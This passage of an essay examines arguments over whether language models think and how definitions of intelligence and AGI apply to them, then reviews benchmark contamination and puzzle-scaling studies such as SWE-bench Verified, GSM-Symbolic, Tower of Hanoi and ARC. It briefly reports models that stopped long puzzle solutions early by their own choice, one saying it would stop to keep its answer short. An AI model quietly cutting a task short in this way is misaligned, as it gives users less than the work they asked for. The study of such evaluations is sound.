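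Marcus and his co-authors add that people often withheld judgement when the evidence was uncertain, whereas models remained confident. That would be a more important difference, but the study's main results are yes-or-no verdicts and rankings of criteria, which don't measure confidence. The results show that a model can weigh criteria differently from untrained people, but experts do that too.

### Text as a random walk

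Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue on more theoretical grounds that models don't judge anything. They describe a model's output as a random walk, in which each token is chosen by chance according to probabilities the model supplies. In their view, nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They therefore consider hallucination the model's normal state, and think it produces truths only when the likely words happen to match the facts or something outside the model corrects it.

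The description is accurate, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. One network might give a high probability to 105 as the first token of the answer to 34957 + 70764 because it has worked out the carry, while another might do so by a lucky guess. Both would be taking a random walk, so we can't tell from the description which of them can add. Researchers can investigate whether a model's internal workings distinguish truth from falsehood.

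### Salvaggio's charge of circularity

Salvaggio objects that engineers use the same tests to build and evaluate language models, which he calls circular. In his view, engineers designed the models to produce the signs by which functionalists recognise thought, so finding those signs proves very little. He would say a model that passes the bar exam behaves *as if* it knows the law.

Engineers also design aeroplanes to fly and then test whether they fly, and nobody calls that circular. The test becomes unreliable when they design for a sign that can appear without what it normally indicates. A warm tone usually indicates that someone cares, but a company can train a model to use a warm tone whether or not the model cares about anyone. Correct answers to new sums are better evidence of being able to add, because that ability consists mostly in getting new sums right.

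Salvaggio accepts something like this for programming. Code either runs or it doesn't, so he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can. He thinks other tasks are different. For example, a lonely person who wants consoling may need company as well as words. His objection is therefore much stronger against evidence from conversation, including the Turing test, than against evidence from mathematics and programming.

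Freire and colleagues suggest that people see minds in fluent text much as they see faces in clouds, a tendency they call linguistic pareidolia. They conclude that the impression of a mind in conversation is weak evidence that a model has one, since a more convincing model might only create a stronger impression. They don't claim that everyone who attributes a mental ability to a model is mistaken.

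### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nobody could learn what words mean from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Text contains only the words, so in their view, a system trained on text alone cannot learn that relation.

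Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in place of the other. It does well at small talk. When she describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it can reply that this is a great idea without knowing what a coconut is. Later she writes that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

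In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became this view's slogan. Stochastic means involving chance, and the term describes a system that strings words together by how probable they are, without reference to their meaning.

The story of the bear has turned out to be a poor prediction about language models. Chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and comment in detail on new inventions. Their advantage over the octopus, which heard only two people chatting, is that they have read a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can still answer that the person who reads the advice gives it its meaning. But no performance could refute that answer, so their argument then depends entirely on whether their account of meaning is right.

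Many models now also train on images, so they can connect the word "coconut" with what coconuts look like, and the original argument doesn't cover them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this kind of access "fundamentally derivative", because another component converts the images into numbers before the model receives them, and the model doesn't explore anything with a body. The lack of exploration is a real difference from people. But the retina also converts light into signals before the brain receives them, so conversion alone can't prevent a system from learning about the world from images.

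Quattrociocchi and colleagues also expect models to misread situations when tone of voice and gesture are missing. They say a model with only a transcript might treat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They accept that newer models are somewhat better at recognising sarcasm and emotion. To find out whether the model is at fault, researchers should compare it with people who read the same transcript, not people who were in the room.

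Other replies reject Bender and Koller's account of meaning. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that the meaning of a word is, in most cases, its use in the language. In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its relations to other concepts. That seems right for a word like "seven". The number can't be touched, and a person knows what the word means if they know that seven comes after six, that it is the sum of three and four, and how to count with it. Text contains plenty of information about such relations. The theory is less convincing for "sour", which someone could always use correctly without knowing what lemons taste like.

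Hilary Putnam pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he had learned it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Language models learned the word from the same community. Whether their "elm" also refers to elms may depend on whether they aim to keep using words as other speakers do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* includes a statement by ChatGPT that it was not designed to do this, but a chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence. The same essay proposes that the training has "implicitly internalized a semantics", along with a conception of the world.

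*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing AI with individuals misses something essential. This is a good reason not to measure human intelligence by one person's exam score, but it is less clearly a reason to say that models have no intelligence, because they learn from what whole communities have written.

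### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, offer an argument with only two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

They call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that its starting beliefs support its conclusions. They defend the first premise by imagining someone who never responds correctly to evidence. They think this person is better described as not thinking at all. For the second premise, they argue that any starting beliefs ChatGPT had would be about patterns in words. It might believe that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is", but that belief is about English text, so it wouldn't support the conclusion that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

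Patterns in text can be evidence about the world, though. Most people learn that Canberra is the capital of Australia by reading or hearing it, and its being in nearly every reference book is a very good reason to believe it. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that people know books are about the world and usually right. The second premise then depends on whether a language model can represent anything beyond text, which is close to Bender and Koller's question.

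*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) disputes the first premise. A maths teacher who finds a wrong step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil made a bad inference, not that the pupil made none. The same goes for animals. Lions in one African reserve have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference. So even a model whose inferences were all bad would be thinking.

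Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that models make inferences at all. They suggest that if models think, they do so only by association, in which one thought brings up another without being a reason for it. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell will make them feel sick in future, even if they learn that that particular serving was poisoned. A good reason can change an inference, but it has no effect on this kind of association. The association can be weakened by extinction, in which the person smells the dish repeatedly without falling ill, or by counterconditioning, in which the smell becomes linked to something pleasant.

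They then ask which of these methods can change a language model. A model that had read only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always follow "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on Wikipedia, where these words rarely occur together, it would gradually switch to "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues count this as extinction. They count it as counterconditioning when developers train a model on low ratings until it stops telling users that their questions are stupid. Raising the temperature also changes a model's output, but Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.

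Conversation looks more like giving a model reasons. If someone shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like learning and not much like association. But they argue that a model's beliefs, if it has any, must be stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that what a user writes can't become a belief, so it can't be the model's reason for anything.

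This is the least convincing step, because something can be a reason without lasting. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he could still follow a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. He could presumably use what someone had just told him as a reason while he kept it in mind. The text of a conversation might let a model do the same. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, so they need to explain why a passing judgement couldn't be a reason.

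Even if they are right, a system that thinks only by association might still solve a wide range of problems. Evidence from inside the models could also bear on their claim. On one theory of inference that they discuss, a thinker infers by following rules that depend on the structure of its thoughts. If researchers found that a model does this, then on that theory it would be making inferences, however its developers had trained it.

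### What one does without preparation

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun objected in May 2026 that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training, and that knowledge and learned skills don't show it. He cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

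If models could solve problems that were new enough, this argument would fail. It is hard to decide what is new enough, because nobody faces a problem entirely without preparation. An adult who solves an unfamiliar puzzle has spent decades looking, counting and working things out. The sum 34957 + 70764 is almost certainly new to a model, but addition isn't. A board game invented yesterday would be newer, though it would still resemble other games. A fair version of LeCun's standard would measure how far both models and people can go beyond their preparation.

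His standard also excludes much of what people ordinarily call intelligence. A doctor who recognises a rare disease because she has read about it is using what Cattell called crystallised ability, which psychologists usually count as part of intelligence. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, takes a middle position. He says he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, and that their reasoning keeps getting more general. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

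Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations that we don't find in people. If they are right, a model might be intelligent even though it fails a puzzle most children can solve. It might also win an olympiad medal without having all the abilities that human medallists share. To test LeCun's claim, we would therefore need to give models and people the same large and varied set of unfamiliar problems.

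## What different definitions of intelligence say about the same model

Anyone who puts together a set of problems to measure intelligence has to decide how much each problem counts, and whether a system that needed more preparation should get less credit. Researchers have decided these questions very differently, so the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Applying different definitions to the same model can show how much of the dispute is about the meaning of the word "intelligence".

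### Success in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent chooses actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

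Their measure adds up the agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. An intelligence test would count 58 as wrong, although the first four numbers don't rule it out.

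Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525, so it is slightly more intelligent by this measure. A specialist that scores 1 only in the most complex environment gets 0.125. Deep Blue is more like this second specialist, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

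Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which will ever stop. There are also infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore proposes a practical version that tests an agent in a sample of environments.

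The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If a language took three digits to describe the first specialist's environment and one to describe the hardest environment, that specialist's total would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the generalist's would stay at 0.525. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent agents, provided the language is simple.

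The weights are more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting the environments. One reason to agree is that an environment counts about a thousand times less for every ten binary digits added to the program that describes it. Describing a hospital ward would take an enormously long program, so success there would add almost nothing to an agent's total.

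### How efficiently a system learns

Legg and Hutter's measure ignores how an agent got its abilities. Chollet thinks this is essential. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill the output of that process. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks of

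value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system encountered in training. Prior knowledge is what the system had at the start, including anything its designers built in. Experience is what it has received since then. Prior knowledge and experience include only information relevant to the task.

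Suppose a person and a machine reach the same standard at a new board game, with a skill value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. Both start with 0.2 units of relevant knowledge. The person needs 0.1 units of experience and scores 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2. The machine needs 5.8 units and scores 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1. If the machine's training also included most of the positions in the test, the generalisation difficulty might drop to 0.06, and its score to 0.01. If the machine had stored every answer, it would score zero. Vast training can therefore lower the score in two ways, by adding experience and by reducing how much the machine has to generalise to pass the test.

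By this definition, a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is less intelligent than one who took a year, other things being equal, contrary to what Chen and his co-authors suggest.

Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. His practical substitute is a series of puzzles called ARC. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The test measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a system takes to solve a game the first time it plays with the number people take. A system that takes 100 steps where a person takes 10 scores 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*.

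But counting actions leaves out everything the system learned before the game began. A high score shows that a trained model learns new games quickly, but not that it needed little training to be able to do so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that such a benchmark might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general.

### Ten human abilities

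*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as an AGI if it has at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. The paper's more than thirty authors include Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed partly from Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised ability and now guides most major intelligence tests for people. The list leaves out physical skills and the sense of touch.

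Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, so a system that matches a well-educated adult on everything gets 100%. The paper gives these scores:

| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
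| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning, finding an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list while holding it in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas, avoiding false memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
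| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Long-term memory storage is the only whole ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, but it also scored zero on two parts of other abilities, avoiding hallucinations and visual reasoning. Both models scored zero on adaptation, which requires working out a hidden rule for sorting cards using only the feedback "right" or "wrong".

The total depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could get 9 points for speed and none for storing memories, and asks whether anything that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the plain average that accounts for how balanced the abilities are. One strict way to do that is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which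 gives GPT-5 0% instead of 57% because at least one of its scores is zero. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept much of this criticism. They warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would score 100% within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a system, but different graders may get different totals.

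### Three verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

Astra can converse, write programs, prove theorems and play games that are new to it. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it must be far ahead of Deep Blue and probably of every earlier language model. But the measure has no pass mark, so we can't use it to decide whether Astra is an AGI. We also can't use it to decide whether Astra is ahead of people, because Legg and Hutter don't know how high people would score. They suspect that human brains are quite specialised for the information our senses provide.

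Many of Astra's skills count for less as evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition, because developers train such models heavily on programming and mathematics, and a person becomes a good programmer after reading far less code. Astra may rate better on unfamiliar games. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that it did very well on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. Calculating a score with Chollet's formula would require knowing how much of Astra's training was relevant to those games, and nobody knows how to work that out for a model of this size.

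Astra would almost certainly beat GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten abilities, but memory storage could still keep it well short of 100%. Forrester notes that Astra lost whatever it had learned during an ARC game once the run ended. A harness that saves notes could help a model recall an address from earlier in the day if a tester asked for it. But Hendrycks and his co-authors regard long inputs and searches of stored documents as ways of making up for a missing ability. If a grader followed them and gave Astra zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, Astra would score 90% and would not count as an AGI.

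A person could know every test result and still say that Astra is more intelligent than any earlier machine, less intelligent than a child who learns from much less, and nearly but not quite an AGI. These statements don't contradict one another, because each uses a different definition. Nor does disagreement about whether Astra is an AGI show that AGI hasn't arrived, since people who disagree about where the threshold is can go on disagreeing however capable a machine becomes. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, also finds that rival definitions lead to incompatible conclusions about Astra, but it argues that the disagreement does show AGI hasn't arrived, because a machine that had really crossed the threshold would end the argument.

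Even definitions based on human performance differ about which people to compare machines with. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that beating randomly chosen people isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. He prefers a comparison with skilled people, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, and concludes that models of early 2026 were not yet AGI. The DeepMind researchers ranked systems from "emerging" to "superhuman" and rated ChatGPT "emerging". But according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, they didn't specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must manage to count as general.

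### Is there one thing to measure?

Some researchers doubt that any single score could be right. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill predicts another much better in people than in language models. A person who can solve advanced mathematics problems can nearly always solve easy ones, but a model may fail an easy one for no obvious reason.

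One of her examples is a math problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant remarks like the one about size. Those models are now old, so the result is little evidence of whether Astra would be misled in the same way. But it shows that a model can score high on standard problems and still have a weakness that we wouldn't expect in a person with the same score.

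Mitchell also criticises the use of human tests on machines. A bar exam covers a small sample of the law, and we assume that someone who passes knows much of the rest. The exam's designers didn't have to allow for candidates who had memorised large parts of the internet. This is a problem for Hendrycks and his co-authors, because psychologists identified the ten abilities they use from the way scores vary between people. They try to address the problem by telling graders to reword questions and not to treat success on any one set of questions as proof. They also cite studies in which many abilities rose together as models received more training computation. That suggests one model can be more capable than another in all these abilities, but it doesn't show that either model's abilities are as even as a person's.

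Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, goes further. She told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and she argues that abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the changeable minds that help them learn also make them poor long-term planners. Such conflicts are a good reason to report several scores, but they don't show that generality is meaningless, because adults can both learn new things and plan, even if they aren't the best at either.

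The psychologist Steven Pinker finds AGI meaningless for a different reason. He thinks people define it either circularly, as being smarter than humans in every way, or as a magical power to solve any problem. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment. For example, a basketball tactic that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will keep building better devices rather than one all-powerful mind.

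Legg and Hutter start from almost the same idea as Pinker but reach the opposite conclusion. If intelligence is success at a goal in an environment, we can reasonably call a system more general when it succeeds in more environments. Pinker is right that no system can be good at everything, but one that was good at nearly everything people do would be remarkable whether or not anyone called it an AGI.

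LeCun and Hassabis argued about the same point in public in December 2025. LeCun had said in an interview that human intelligence is not general at all. He said we are specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people, and seem general to ourselves only because we can't imagine the problems that are beyond us. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and built airliners.

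LeCun answered that a person with unlimited pens and paper can compute anything, but is hopelessly inefficient at most of it. His example was the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. A visual task sorts the possible patterns of signals in those fibres into two groups, such as "cat" and "not a cat". Ten fibres, each on or off, can form 1,024 patterns, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to sort those into two groups. With a million fibres, there are so many possible tasks that a brain could carry out only a vanishingly small share of them.

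The calculation is sound, but Yudkowsky's reply to the "no free lunch" argument applies here too, because almost all of those tasks follow no pattern. Hassabis's reply also has a gap, because a brain may be unable to learn in a lifetime what it could learn in unlimited time. LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He objects to calling the human level "general", while Hassabis thinks the word fits. Either could accept the other's usage without changing his view of what brains or machines can do.

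### Moving the goalposts and lowering the bar

People who think AI is already intelligent often accuse sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence as machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the view that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. It also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever a machine gains an ability we thought was uniquely human, we decide the ability was merely mechanical.

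It is fair to replace a test after discovering that a system can pass it without the ability it was supposed to measure, but not merely because a machine has passed. Many people expected a machine that beat the world chess champion to be able to think about other things too. Deep Blue couldn't, so chess turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence. Short typed conversations also turned out to be a poor test, since ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o in one experiment.

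Marcus makes the opposite charge, that people who announce AGI have lowered the standard for it. In the longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues, Marcus and his co-authors say the meaning of AGI was broadly stable for many years, and they cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard. They object to later definitions based on benchmarks or economically useful work.

The practical meaning of AGI is at least as old as the one Marcus prefers. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in a little-noticed paper on military technology, for systems that could do the work of human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Huxiu recounts that Legg suggested the name independently a few years later, when a group of researchers needed a title for a book. Legg and Hutter's paper defines a scale of intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI.

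Marcus has a stronger case about some recent claims. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang said earlier in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra met them. But the first of its four stages of AGI requires only that a system work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, and few people would call that general.

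Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include Marcus, also published their standard in advance, which makes it harder for either side to change it unnoticed. But the tests can still get harder, because they describe the abilities and let graders use the best tests available at the time. They gain some protection from this, since developers can't train models on a fixed list of questions. Contracts need firmer terms than this. Under an agreement from October 2025, Microsoft kept certain rights to OpenAI's technology until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. Huxiu reports that the companies have since replaced this condition with a fixed period, so they no longer need to agree on what AGI is.

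### Disagreements that remain

Chen and Todd could settle much of their disagreement by saying which people they are comparing models with. A model might know more law than almost any non-lawyer and still be worse than a good lawyer at running a case. That would support both Chen's claim that it matches individual humans and Todd's claim that it doesn't match skilled ones.

A shared definition would not change Searle's or Feser's views. None of the three measures depends on what goes on inside a system, except that Chollet's subtracts credit for what the system already knew. Legg and Hutter explicitly set no limits on how an agent works. A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score on their measure only by following a mathematical rule. Searle would deny that it understood anything, even if he and Legg agreed on every prediction about what it would do.

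Other disagreements are about facts. People who accept Chollet's definition can still disagree about whether a model solved a new puzzle by working it out or because it had trained on thousands of similar ones. People who define intelligence by the ten abilities can disagree about whether a model with notes will remember what matters after three months on a job. In both cases, they expect different results from the same experiment, so the experiment can show that at least one of them is wrong.

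## Whether models solve problems they have not seen

Testing models on new problems could settle much of this dispute, because a "stochastic parrot" should fail on them, while a system with some general ability should still do fairly well. But it is hard to know what a model has seen, since companies rarely publish their models' training data.

### When the answers are online

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which inflates its score. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, is a clear case. Its 500 problems come from 12 software projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix. It doesn't get the tests that check the fix. But the projects are public, so the fixes written by human programmers are online.

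OpenAI stopped using the test in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns about each problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or repairs. Gemini reproduced parts of one problem's description and repair, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number.

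OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of these had tests that rejected correct repairs. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the problem description.

The audit found faults in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 hardest problems it covered and 16.4% of all 500. It didn't cover the other 362. Bad tests lower scores, while contamination raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it recalled from a later version of the software an option that the tests required but the description left out.

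The audit doesn't report how many problems the models had memorised, or how many points this added to their scores. It is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores on this test, but it doesn't show that the models can't program. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### Old questions with new numbers

One way to deal with contamination is to change the details of familiar questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of primary-school mathematics, into templates. They filled in different names and numbers to make 50 versions of each question, then tested 25 models. Twenty-one of the models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing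 the names. The lower scores suggest that some models had seen the originals in training, but the drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B, a small model, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Luck alone could produce a gap that large, because each set had only 100 questions. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would typically have best and worst scores about 18 points apart over 50 such sets.

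Irrelevant remarks, like the one in Mitchell's kiwi problem, lowered the models' scores by up to 65%, which is hard to explain by luck. But none of the models tested is newer than 2024.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers can also make a problem larger until the model fails. At Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In the other puzzles, the player swaps two groups of checkers, rearranges stacks of blocks, or gets pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

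The researchers concentrated on reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero, at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. The models failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the method for solving the puzzle. Close to the point of collapse, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the token limit.

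A collapse like this doesn't have to mean the model has no grasp of the method. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right and never corrects a mistake would finish a seven-disk puzzle 53% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 28% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle 0.6% of the time. Such errors would also explain why giving models the method didn't help, because the difficulty would be in carrying it out. They wouldn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th with twelve.

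*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply largely written by the chatbot Claude, attributes the failures to the design of the experiment. Each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before this limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early. One model wrote that it would stop there to keep its answer from getting too long.

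The reply is right that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. But the models also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The test included only a few trials. A more serious weakness is that this program appears in many introductory programming textbooks, so the models may have memorized it.

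*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles more carefully. When the researchers left out the impossible versions, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the solution in stages, so the limit on output does not fully explain their failures.

Later that year, researchers at the company Cognizant used language models to solve a 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They prompted the models for one move at a time and took several votes on each. This shows that errors don't have to build up in a long task. It is weak evidence that models can solve new problems, because people supplied the method and divided up the work.

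A model's familiarity with a puzzle may still affect whether it can solve it. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes far fewer moves. They suspect that such river puzzles are rarer on the internet. Lawsen points out that the next move in the Tower of Hanoi is always easy to work out, while other puzzles require a search among possible moves. Both explanations could be true, and it is hard to tell them apart using a puzzle as famous as the Tower of Hanoi.

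### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed his ARC tests so that nobody could prepare for a particular problem. A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The person or machine taking the test must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "every object falls to the bottom", and apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialised knowledge, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist.

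Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that scores rose slowly at first. A program that searched through huge numbers of possible rules won the first competition in 2020 with 20%. Over the next few years, developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger, yet the best score was still around 34% in early 2024. Then systems that used more computation on each task during the test began to succeed. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $200 a task, and 88% at about $20,000 a task.

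ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole with the same shape. The public version of o3, which had scored 53% on the first test, scored 3% on this one. By February 2026, an updated version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper on the third version, gives a reason to be suspicious of such rapid progress. The tasks reach a model as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gave some to Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's chain of thought referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours or named the test. The model must have learned a good deal about ARC in training.

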